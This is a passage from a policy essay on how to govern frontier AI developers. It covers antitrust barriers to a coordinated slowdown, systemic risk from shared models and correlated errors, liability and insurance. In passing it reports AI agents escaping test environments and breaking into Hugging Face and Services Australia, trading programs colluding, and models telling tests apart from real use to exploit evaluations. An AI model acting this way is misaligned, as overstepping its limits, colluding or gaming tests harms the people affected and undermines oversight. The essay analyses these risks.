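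The government has given companies little guidance on what they may agree among themselves. The federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and did not ask the public about a replacement until February 2026, according to the American Action Forum, a policy institute. A company can ask the agencies to review a plan in advance, but the legal forum Just Security notes that an answer often takes months.

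Lawfare suggests that Congress could protect safety work with an antitrust exemption like the one for sharing information about cyberattacks. The antitrust agencies could also state that they will weigh the benefits of such work against its harm to competition. These steps would help with joint testing. An agreement to limit the speed of progress is a harder case, because its purpose is to reduce competition.

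Officials have given the companies conflicting signals. On September 3, five state legislators who sponsored the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois urged developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development immediately. They reasoned in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. But their statement does not protect developers from federal antitrust law.

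The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is understandable, because an exemption broad enough to cover a slowdown might also cover an agreement that only protected the leading companies' profits.

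Even if companies were allowed to agree on a limit, they would still have to check on each other, because a secret advance is most valuable when everyone else is keeping to the limit. Counting a company's chips doesn't show how it uses them, since the same chips can serve customers, train stronger models and run safety experiments. Knowing that a project is labeled as safety research may not be enough either, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable.

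Amodei therefore treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any commitment on the pace of development, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this, because evaluators who report on unreleased AI systems shorten the time a company can cheat unnoticed. But if only one company has evaluators, they tell it nothing about its rivals.

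Foreign competitors would limit the effect of even a perfectly verified American agreement. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped completely, the rival would need about a year to catch up.

That is far less than the 51 months of delay under Gan's common rule. When he limits the delay to 12 months, three companies following the best rule put 7.7% of compute into capability research and finish in 30 months. The chance of catastrophe is then 47%, compared with 75% in the race and 6% without that limit. On these assumptions, an agreement among American companies would be well worth having, but most of the possible gain would depend on foreign developers slowing down too.

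### Whether the leaders have room to slow down

Some critics think developers exaggerate how trapped they are. Sacks made this point when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Most of these models rest on the assumption that the first developer to arrive gets most of the prize, but customers can switch to a better product that arrives later. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a follower might even do better than the leader by learning from the leader's work.

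By Gan's figures, if a head start counts for half as much, three racing companies put about 8% of their compute into capability research instead of 50%. They finish in 29 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49%. So if companies overestimate the prize, much of the pressure to race comes from that mistake, and correcting it could ease the pressure. But a 49% risk is still far above the 6% under a common rule.

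A company with a clear lead can also give up some of it for safety, as the leader does in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Some developers have slowed down alone. OpenAI paused training after the attack on Hugging Face and again in September, when its agents escaped from another test environment, according to Fortune. Anthropic delayed its next main training run by six weeks, though no law required it to.

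These delays are evidence that companies can sometimes wait. But a delay of weeks sets a company back much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and a company that has just had an accident may need to stop for its own protection. A company with a shorter lead falls behind sooner if it slows down, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company that says it has no time to spare is right.

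## Risks that a check of a single company cannot see

A developer could test a model for as long as it wanted, find nothing wrong, and still expose society to serious harm by releasing it. Some failures depend on how many institutions rely on the same model or on what other companies' AI systems are doing at the time, neither of which an audit of one company can measure.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

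In finance, systemic risk concerns how failures combine. A bank's loss, however large, isn't systemic if it stops at that bank.

The EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently. Article 3 defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affects the European market, through the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the businesses that build on its model to their customers. The code of practice that accompanies the Act names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the code must also look for others.

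The two meanings of "systemic" overlap only in part. The Act covers the risk that a chatbot helps a terrorist make a pathogen, which might kill thousands without any failure spreading from one institution to another. If a hundred hospitals scheduled their staff with the same mediocre model and a faulty update stopped it, the failure would be systemic in the financial sense but would have little to do with high-impact capabilities. The Act does give some weight to reach. When the European Commission considers adding a smaller model to the top category, it presumes a high market impact if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

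### The same average, a different disaster

Suppose a hundred banks each use AI to approve payments, and each bank's system has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, an average of one system fails per year, and the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in 13 million.

If all the banks use one model, and their systems fail only when it does, the average is still one failure a year. But in 99 years out of 100 no system fails, and in the other year they all fail at once.

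The last column of the table assumes that damage grows with the square of the number of failures. For example, customers of one failed bank can often pay another way, but that is much harder if every bank fails.

| Arrangement | Average failures a year | Chance that ten or more fail | Chance that all fail | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred independent systems | 1 | 1 in 13 million | Practically zero | 2 |
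| Four independent suppliers with 25 banks each | 1 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million | 26 |
| One supplier | 1 | 1% | 1% | 100 |

Group failures happen more often with four suppliers than with one, because any of the four can fail. But each failure stops only a quarter of the banks.

An examiner who visits one bank will find a 1% risk under all three arrangements. To tell them apart, the examiner would have to know which suppliers the other 99 banks use.

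Banks can create this danger by each making a sensible choice for itself. Suppose the shared model fails in 0.8% of years. Each bank then lowers its own risk by switching to it, and the average number of failures falls from 1 to 0.8 a year. But the chance that ten or more banks fail in the same year rises from one in 13 million to one in 125. This is an externality, because each bank that switches adds to a danger that falls mostly on other people.

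### Different models, same mistakes

The four-supplier arrangement helps only if the suppliers' models fail independently. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different models make different mistakes. They used thousands of multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one covering 349 models and the other 71. Two good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer.

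On the smaller leaderboard, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that both answered incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. On the larger leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the startup Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

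A bank that adds a second supplier may therefore gain less protection than it expects. Using one AI model to check another has the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues had models grade one another, the graders overrated weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves.

The researchers also simulated hiring, with up to 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model and so invited the same people, 75% would get none.

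Not all of that 20% is error, since some applicants were a poor fit. Sharing a model also had a benefit in a fuller simulation, where each firm hired one person, because the applicants who found jobs got employers they liked better. Firms chose best with the latest models, whose accuracy outweighed the similarity of their judgments.

The study tested models from 2024 and earlier on multiple-choice questions, which reveal little about how an agent fails during a long task. Two good models may also pick the same wrong answer because it is nearly right. The 60% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often current models would fail together in a bank. But it is good evidence that buying models from different companies doesn't guarantee that they will fail independently.

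### Dependence on a few suppliers

Institutions can also fail together when a shared supplier stops working. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. The failure did not involve AI, but AI suppliers can also change a product for all their customers at once.

The best figures on dependence on AI suppliers come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey of firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems that firms consider most important, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). Another account of the survey, *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that three suppliers make up 79% of the cloud and computing relationships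 that firms reported. Only 24% of firms said they understood their outside systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances.

The survey relies on self-reports from about 100 firms. The 79% is a share of relationships, not of important services, so it doesn't measure how much would stop if one supplier failed. The figure on assurances is more worrying, because if most customers accept the supplier's word, a mistake in the supplier's own checks can reach all of them without anyone else having looked for it.

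The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* sets out three scenarios for how AI-assisted hacking could affect finance. In the middle one, big banks strengthen their defenses, but attackers break into a smaller supplier that many banks use. Several banks then lose the same service at once, which could also happen if the supplier shut itself down as a precaution.

Even in the best scenario, banks may come to depend on a few AI developers to find and repair flaws in their software. They will also have to install repairs more often, and each hurried repair could break something. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number.

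Dependence can also make a dangerous model harder to withdraw. When Anthropic took Fable 5 off the market in June 2026 to comply with export controls, every customer lost it at the same time. If banks had needed it to process payments, the government's order would have caused a systemic failure. A regulator with the power to block models may hesitate to block the most widely used ones.

### Many agents in one market

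AI systems can also do damage together when each one works as intended. Suppose ten investment funds each have an AI agent that sells if a share price falls too far below its peak, and each sale pushes the price down by half a percentage point of that peak. If all ten agents sell at a 2% fall, the fall grows to 7%. If instead one agent sells at 2%, the next at 3% and so on up to 11%, the first sale takes the fall only to 2.5%, so no other agent sells. Each fund's rule looks prudent by itself, and an inspector would have to compare all ten to see the danger.

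Agents may also learn to cooperate against everyone else. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by Wharton School researchers in which trading programs could manipulate prices without communicating, just by responding repeatedly to one another's trades. An investigator looking for an illegal agreement between the programs' owners would find none.

According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), firms deciding whether to use AI agents may not take enough account of the costs to others, such as more payment fraud or markets more prone to sharp movements. The July report also describes a problem for payments, which it credits to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). An AI model can respond differently to the same request, but a payment system has to produce a predictable and legally certain result, even in a crisis.

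Firms have been cautious so far. In the survey, 80% used AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to carry out trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI make trading decisions by itself. Most evidence about markets full of AI agents therefore comes from simulations. The Bank of England is helping to build another simulation, Project Logos, in which language models manage investments in an artificial market.

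Outside finance, a large group of OpenAI's agents already coordinated in ways the company didn't intend when they attacked Hugging Face. Because all of the agents belonged to OpenAI, it could give investigators their transcripts. If agents from ten companies coordinated, each company would have only part of the record.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could slowly lose power even without a sudden failure or an AI system that seeks power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice give people some direct control. Employers also need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can ignore human welfare for long. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labor, and consumer spending makes up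 around 70% of the economy.

If AI replaces most of that labor, institutions have less reason to look after people. For example, a government that raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages loses 8% of its revenue when a bad policy cuts wages by a tenth. If it raises only 10% that way, it loses 1%, so it has a much weaker financial reason to avoid the policy.

Competition pushes each institution to depend less on people. A company that insists on human decisions when AI makes better and faster ones will lose business to a company that doesn't. Governments could intervene, but companies that grow rich from AI can spend some of that money to influence politics and public opinion. When one institution depends less on people, it becomes harder for people to correct the others.

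In the milder version, people stay wealthy but have little say over what the economy produces. In the worst version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities even though total output is growing. Testing the models one by one might reveal nothing wrong, because each could be doing what its owner asked.

This is the most speculative of the dangers. Kulveit and colleagues explain how it could happen and cite some history, but they don't estimate how likely it is. One reason for doubt is that labor's share of American income has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite enormous changes in technology. They reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to more complex ones, whereas AI could compete with people at almost all mental work.

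*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI progress continues without interruption. But workers who lose their jobs can still vote, and they could elect a government that slows automation or shares out its profits. The disagreement is largely about whether voters would do this while governments still depended on them. Sharing the profits would prevent poverty, but wouldn't by itself restore people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

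### What a developer's own assessment leaves out

Developers' safety frameworks mostly concern what a single model can do, such as help make a weapon or evade human control. A developer can test for these abilities by running the model, but assessing wider dangers takes information from many organizations.

| Danger | What an assessor needs to know | Who can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mistakes | Whether rival models fail on the same tasks | Anyone who can test all of them |
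| Shared suppliers | What stops when the model stops, and what backups exist | Customers |
| Interacting agents | How agents from different firms respond to one another | Each firm knows only about its own agents |
| Loss of human influence | How far institutions still depend on people | Governments, in part |

Developers know who their customers are and how heavily each one uses a model, and they could publish totals for each industry. But a developer may not know whether a bank uses its model to summarize emails or to approve payments, or whether the bank could manage without it. The developer also has little commercial reason to make customers less dependent on its model, since a customer who can't easily leave is worth more.

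Some of the missing comparisons could take little extra work. Kim and colleagues measured shared mistakes on the two leaderboards using existing answers, and they urge the people who run leaderboards to track such correlations continuously. Loss of human influence is much harder to assess, and even a perfectly honest developer couldn't manage it alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the work of managing it would have to happen "downstream" of the developer, in how society adopts AI and makes sure that people's needs are met.

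### How far existing regulators cover these risks

One reply is that sector regulators already look across firms. Financial regulators have long experience with failures that spread, and they can test many firms together or make a bank prepare for a supplier's collapse. The Financial Stability Board coordinates their work internationally. Oezcan (2025), a member of its secretariat, concludes in the presentation *AI and Financial Stability* that existing frameworks address many of the vulnerabilities, but that gaps in the data call for more work.

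Those gaps are large. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) summarizes what authorities in 19 jurisdictions said about how they track AI. A large majority collected data on which firms use it, though they defined AI in different ways. Only a few collected data on whether AI leads firms to trade alike, which an authority would need to spot the danger in the ten-fund example.

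British regulators have been more active than most. In April 2026, the Bank of England denied a parliamentary committee's accusation that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), the Bank was already running simulations and scenario exercises, including tests of whether AI agents would behave like a herd.

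The Bank of England has grown more worried about AI over the year. In March it found little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the financial system, partly because firms thought it too unpredictable for important decisions. By July it judged that AI had significantly raised the risk from cyberattacks and software failures. The November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that shared technologies and providers are tying financial firms more closely together. It also discusses what could happen when AI agents at different institutions interact or react to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

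The November report also warns about companies borrowing to pay for AI. The Bank expects the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from financially strong companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Disappointing profits could therefore hurt lenders well outside the technology industry. A sudden legal limit on AI progress might hurt them too, which is a reason to introduce any such limit predictably.

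Critics can also object that the term "systemic risk" now covers too many things. Bengio and colleagues apply it to effects on the labor market and human autonomy, while the EU code applies it to weapons. The objection is fair because these problems need different remedies. A backup supplier keeps payments running during an outage, but it does nothing about a pathogen or lost jobs. A narrower term would make it clearer which regulator should act, though it wouldn't reduce the dangers.

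Existing regulators are best able to help when a bank depends too much on one cloud company, because a supervisor can order the bank to arrange an alternative. They are less able to help when the problem lies with the supplier. Britain has created a regime for supervising technology companies that are critical to finance, but in July the Bank of England was still stressing the need to put it into operation. The Bank also acknowledges that the speed of software repairs depends partly on frontier developers and volunteer maintainers, whom it doesn't regulate. Nor can it tell a hospital to stop using the same model as the banks.

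## What liability, insurance, customers and investors can correct

In the example of an early release, the developer bore only a tenth of the harm it caused. Market forces can raise that share. Victims can sue, insurers can charge more for dangerous conduct, and customers, recruits and investors can go elsewhere. If these pressures made developers bear nearly all the harm, they would have good reason to be careful even without a new regulator.

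### When the harm is larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the harm it could cause. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its expected liability is $100 million. A $300 million precaution that removed the risk would leave society $700 million better off. The developer won't buy it, because it would spend $300 million to save $100 million.

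Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the general theory. An injurer can spend *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p* of an accident. Society wants the level of care that minimizes

*x* + *p* × harm

An injurer that isn't averse to risk, and whose assets are smaller than the harm, minimizes

*x* + *p* × assets

When a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, it spends less on care the fewer assets it has, and below some level of assets it spends nothing. The shortfall can also lead companies into activities they should avoid altogether. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

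The leading developers are now too rich to fit the $10 billion example. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at $965 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the blogger Mowshowitz, reports that the company has $131 billion on hand. In the example, any developer worth more than $30 billion would buy the precaution if it expected courts to make it pay for the damage. The threat of lawsuits might therefore make a large developer take seriously the damage from an internet takeover, which Amodei fears could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

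Liability does much less about a disaster on the scale of a pandemic. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, about ten times Anthropic's value. Much of that value also consists of profits investors expect, which might vanish after a disaster. The prospect of losing them gives shareholders some deterrent, but victims couldn't collect them.

Smaller developers still fit the example. A rich company can also limit its liability by moving dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. When Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in 1990, shippers and cargo owners soon began taking steps to reduce their exposure.

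### Proving fault and cause

A developer's wealth matters only if a court orders the developer to pay. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was.

In Shavell's model, a company with limited assets has a stronger incentive to take precautions under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a $60 million precaution would halve the 1% risk in the example. Under strict liability, the $10 billion developer would still face a 0.5% chance of losing everything. The precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $50 million, so the developer wouldn't buy it. Under negligence, if courts regarded the precaution as reasonable care, buying it would end the developer's liability and save an expected $100 million.

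That advantage disappears if nobody can say what reasonable care is. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines how American tort law, the law on compensation for harm, would treat AI accidents. In his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, he explains that a victim would have to identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury, and that declining to build or release the system doesn't count. If researchers don't know how to keep agents reliably within their assigned task, the victim may be unable to identify such a step.

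Cause can be as hard to prove as fault. Weil is fairly hopeful about proving cause, because investigators can often trace an AI system's actions to a particular company, which they can't do with a ton of carbon dioxide. The two break-ins by OpenAI's agents only partly support his view. OpenAI identified the agents as its own, but Services Australia didn't know about the intrusion until OpenAI wrote to it. A company has a reason to keep poor records if it expects victims to find out only when it tells them.

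Even a developer that could pay the full $100 billion may be too careless if its victims often lose in court. If they have a one-in-four chance of winning, its expected liability is $250 million, so it still won't spend $300 million on the precaution.

### Charging for near misses

Weil first proposes that courts or legislatures apply strict liability to AI systems whose behavior their makers can't predict or control, as American law already does for abnormally dangerous activities. Victims would not have to prove fault. But strict liability alone can't deal with a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves no working courts, and Weil thinks most of the expected harm comes from such catastrophes.

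His remedy is punitive damages, which a court adds to ordinary compensation. After a small accident, the court would also charge the developer for the related catastrophe it had risked. Suppose a weakness in a system has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, an expected harm of $1 billion, and a 10% chance of causing a small accident first. If the court adds $10 billion to the damages for the small accident, the developer expects to pay 10% of that, or $1 billion. It then bears the full expected cost of the disaster, and pays while it still has the money.

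If the small accident has only a 0.5% chance of happening, the extra damages would have to be $200 billion, which the developer couldn't pay, so it is judgment-proof again. Weil concedes that his framework wouldn't work well if near misses are rare or if executives expect them to be. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely. He would therefore allow the extra damages only where the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small accident also reduce the larger risk.

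The attack on Hugging Face is a natural test case. Ordinary compensation for some compromised datasets and credentials would mean little to OpenAI. Punitive damages could be enormous or modest, depending on whether the court believed that similar agents might soon take over the internet. Judges would have to estimate the odds of something that has never happened, as officials would in setting Pigou's tax.

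Existing law is also an obstacle, because punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that didn't occur. He thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change this. A statute could also specify in advance what developers would owe, whereas courts can only decide cases as they arrive, which may be too slow if AI improves very fast.

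### When an insurer acts as a regulator

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. American fire insurers founded the association that still drafts the country's model fire codes, and car insurers funded the institute whose crash tests have shaped vehicle design for decades. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, gives both examples and argues that insurance could discipline AI in the same way.

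Insurance can also make people careless, because someone else pays for their accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose the law requires the $10 billion developer to insure itself for the full $100 billion, at a premium equal to the expected claims:

| | Cost to the developer without the $300 million precaution | Cost with it | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured | $100 million | $300 million | No |
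| Insured, and the insurer can check | $1 billion | $300 million | Yes |
| Insured, and the insurer can't check | $1 billion | $1.3 billion | No |

An insurer that can check whether the developer has taken the precaution charges nothing if it has and $1 billion if it hasn't. An insurer that can't check has to assume it hasn't, and charges $1 billion either way. The developer may then take less care than it would without insurance, because an uninsured developer would spend $50 million to remove the risk to its own $10 billion, while an insured one gains nothing by doing so. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same general result that compulsory cover tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and to weaken the incentive to take care if they can't.

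Judgment-proof companies, which couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, have little reason to buy full insurance unless the law requires it. $900 million of the $1 billion premium would pay for harm that other people would otherwise bear.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance can work as regulation only if there is a distortion for it to correct and the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. Trout finds several such distortions in frontier AI. Developers race for market share, and each underinvests in safety research because rivals share the benefits. An accident like Three Mile Island would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including careful companies. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident.

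Liability could improve developers' incentives most for catastrophes that harm people other than their customers. Customers can stop buying a product that injures them, so the market already gives developers some reason to prevent ordinary product accidents.

Insurers can reduce moral hazard by leaving the client to pay the first part of each loss, setting premiums according to its precautions, inspecting it, and refusing cover if it ignores a safety standard. But they can also compete for business by asking fewer questions, so Trout favors a single specialist insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. A mutual's members would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected. He doesn't expect such an insurer to appear without a legal mandate, and he would bar developers from meeting the mandate through a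 captive, a subsidiary that a company sets up to insure itself.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, one of the specialist AI insurers that CSIS lists, which could gain from a mandate. He states that the company didn't fund the research. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff take the opposite view. Trout quotes them in a summary for the research institute LawAI as saying that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI safety risks in ways that lead firms to reduce them. Both sides agree that insurers won't do this well by default.

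### What insurers cover now

The market in 2026 meets few of Trout's conditions.

| Condition | What exists |
|---|---|
| Developers have cover for catastrophes | OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million for new AI risks in October 2025 |
| Insurers can see how careful a client is | Insurers collect little data even on whether clients use AI |
| One specialist insurer covers the leading developers | Small specialists sell policies that pay at most $25 million to $50 million |
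| Developers can't insure themselves through captives | OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored doing so |

OpenAI's $300 million would cover 0.3% of the harm in the $100 billion example. Anthropic's insurance didn't fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers's *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026). In its October filing for a stock-market listing, the company warned that a severe incident could be too large or too unfamiliar for all the world's insurers together to cover (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026).

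Ordinary businesses are losing cover too. Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, and people in the trade generally assumed that they covered it. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this omission could lead to disputed claims. According to CSIS, more than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI, and state officials had approved over 80% of such requests by April. Insurers may not use the exclusions they get approved, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, found in November that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies.

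Insurers have two reasons for retreating from AI coverage. They stay solvent by collecting premiums from many clients whose accidents happen at different times, but a defect in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. They also have few past claims on which to base premiums. CSIS cites AI losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars for an airline chatbot's mistake to $1.5 billion for Anthropic's copyright settlement.

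An insurance exclusion gives a hospital or bank a reason to use less AI, but gives the developer little reason to make a safer model, because developers' contracts push most losses onto their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees from the previous twelve months. A customer that pays $200,000 a year and loses $5 million because of the model can recover at most $200,000. Developers make an exception for claims that their models infringe intellectual property. Large customers report accepting terms from AI developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because only a few companies sell frontier models. These contracts don't bind outsiders such as Hugging Face, who can still sue for the full amount of their losses.

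Cyber insurance may show how AI insurance will develop. According to Semafor, insurers lost heavily on cyber policies in the 2010s because they had little history to go on, then raised premiums, narrowed their cover and built better risk models. CSIS draws two lessons that are hard to reconcile. It credits cyber insurers with setting the security standards that businesses followed in practice, but also says they never developed a way to verify those standards, and so could price the risk but not control it. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, while Amodei fears an internet takeover within six to twelve months.

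For the largest losses, CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a public backstop like the one for nuclear power. Private insurers wouldn't cover American reactors at a price utilities could pay, so in 1957 Congress agreed to back the reactors with public money. Bengio has called for governments to require AI companies to carry liability insurance on the nuclear model. A backstop would help compensate victims. But if taxpayers cover all losses above a certain amount, a developer has no more reason to prevent those losses than a judgment-proof one does, unless it pays a premium that reflects the danger.

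### Customers who pay for safer models

Businesses that build on a frontier model have their own reasons to want it to be safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with AI chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, so the agency would pay for a safer model.

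The developer first chooses how much safety training to do. It then bargains with each agency over the access fee, the agencies add training of their own, and finally they compete for customers. An agency's cost of serving a customer is

*a* + *b* / *N*^*β*

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* reflects how costly the remaining accidents are, *N* is the effective amount of safety training data, and *β* measures how quickly more data helps. If *β* is 0.5, an agency needs four times as much data to halve the cost of accidents.

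In this economic model, the developer pays for none of the accidents, but it can still profit from preventing them because it can charge more for a safer AI system. Bargaining leaves it with only part of the gain. Suppose extra training costs the developer $10 million and saves four agencies $4 million each. The industry would gain $6 million overall. But if the developer can recover only half of the $16 million in savings through higher fees, it would lose $2 million, so it doesn't do the training.

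Competition pushes the agencies the other way. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. Each agency therefore generally invests more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, though the extra investment may still be good for travelers.

A legal minimum for safety raises investment in the model, but a strict minimum reduces profits and might slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. Making the developer liable for accidents produces similar results to leaving the agencies to bear the cost, perhaps because the two sides can adjust the fee to reflect who pays.

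Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. It also counts only accidents that cost one of the firms money. A travel agency will pay to stop its chatbot from misleading travelers, but it gains nothing from paying OpenAI to keep agents in an internal test from breaking into Hugging Face. Customers' demand for safety can therefore greatly improve a product while barely affecting the dangers that developers cite when they ask for regulation.

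### Why buyers struggle to judge safety

Customers can reward a safer model only if they can recognize one. Suppose extra safety costs a developer $10 per user and is worth $30 to the buyer, but buyers know only that one in four developers who claim to provide it does. They will pay at most $7.50 extra for the claim. The honest developer can't recover its $10, so it stops providing the extra safety, and the claim becomes worthless. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars, where sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't.

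Customers can learn a model's price and speed within an hour, and trying it out will show them its common errors, but it is unlikely to reveal rare ones. If one model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks and another once in a million, a bank that tries each on 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no disaster even from the worse one.

Formal tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so tests can miss a dangerous ability. A customer running its own tests faces the same difficulty as the developer, with less skill and less access. This helps explain why 81% of British financial firms rely mainly on their suppliers' assurances about AI.

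Trustworthy outside inspections would let buyers pay for safety with more confidence, and insurers could use the same results to set premiums. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organizations to carry out these inspections. Even then, customers might not reward caution if it meant waiting for a better product. Anthropic warns in its filing that delaying or withholding a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position and its relationships with customers.

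### Recruits and reputation

Amodei believes that another set of market pressures has made the industry safer. In the November essay, he calls this the "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and benefits from it, giving its competitors a reason to copy it. He stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

His main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which people benefit others by pursuing their own interests.

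Competition for staff can plausibly spread safety practices where skilled people are scarce. If a practice costs $5 million a year and helps attract a researcher worth $20 million to the company, a rival has a commercial reason to adopt it. By the same reasoning, the rival has a commercial reason to reject a practice that delays a major model and loses a billion dollars in sales. Recruits can also reward only the practices they know about, though they understand AI better than most customers and may learn more from friends inside a company than an outsider could from its published policies.

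Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies that copied them, so outsiders can't check his account. Some evidence supports him. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the White House Accord encouraged embedded evaluators across the industry soon after Anthropic had committed to them. But governments were also pressing for frameworks at the time, and the Accord was a government initiative, so neither case isolates the effect of competition for recruits.

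Reputation can make caution profitable. When Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a commentator in Insurance Times said that being seen as the laboratory that doesn't release the dangerous system was a strong strategic position. He suspected both a real jump in capability and some favorable framing. A company that is cautious for the sake of its reputation may still do the right thing, but it will prefer precautions that the public notices.

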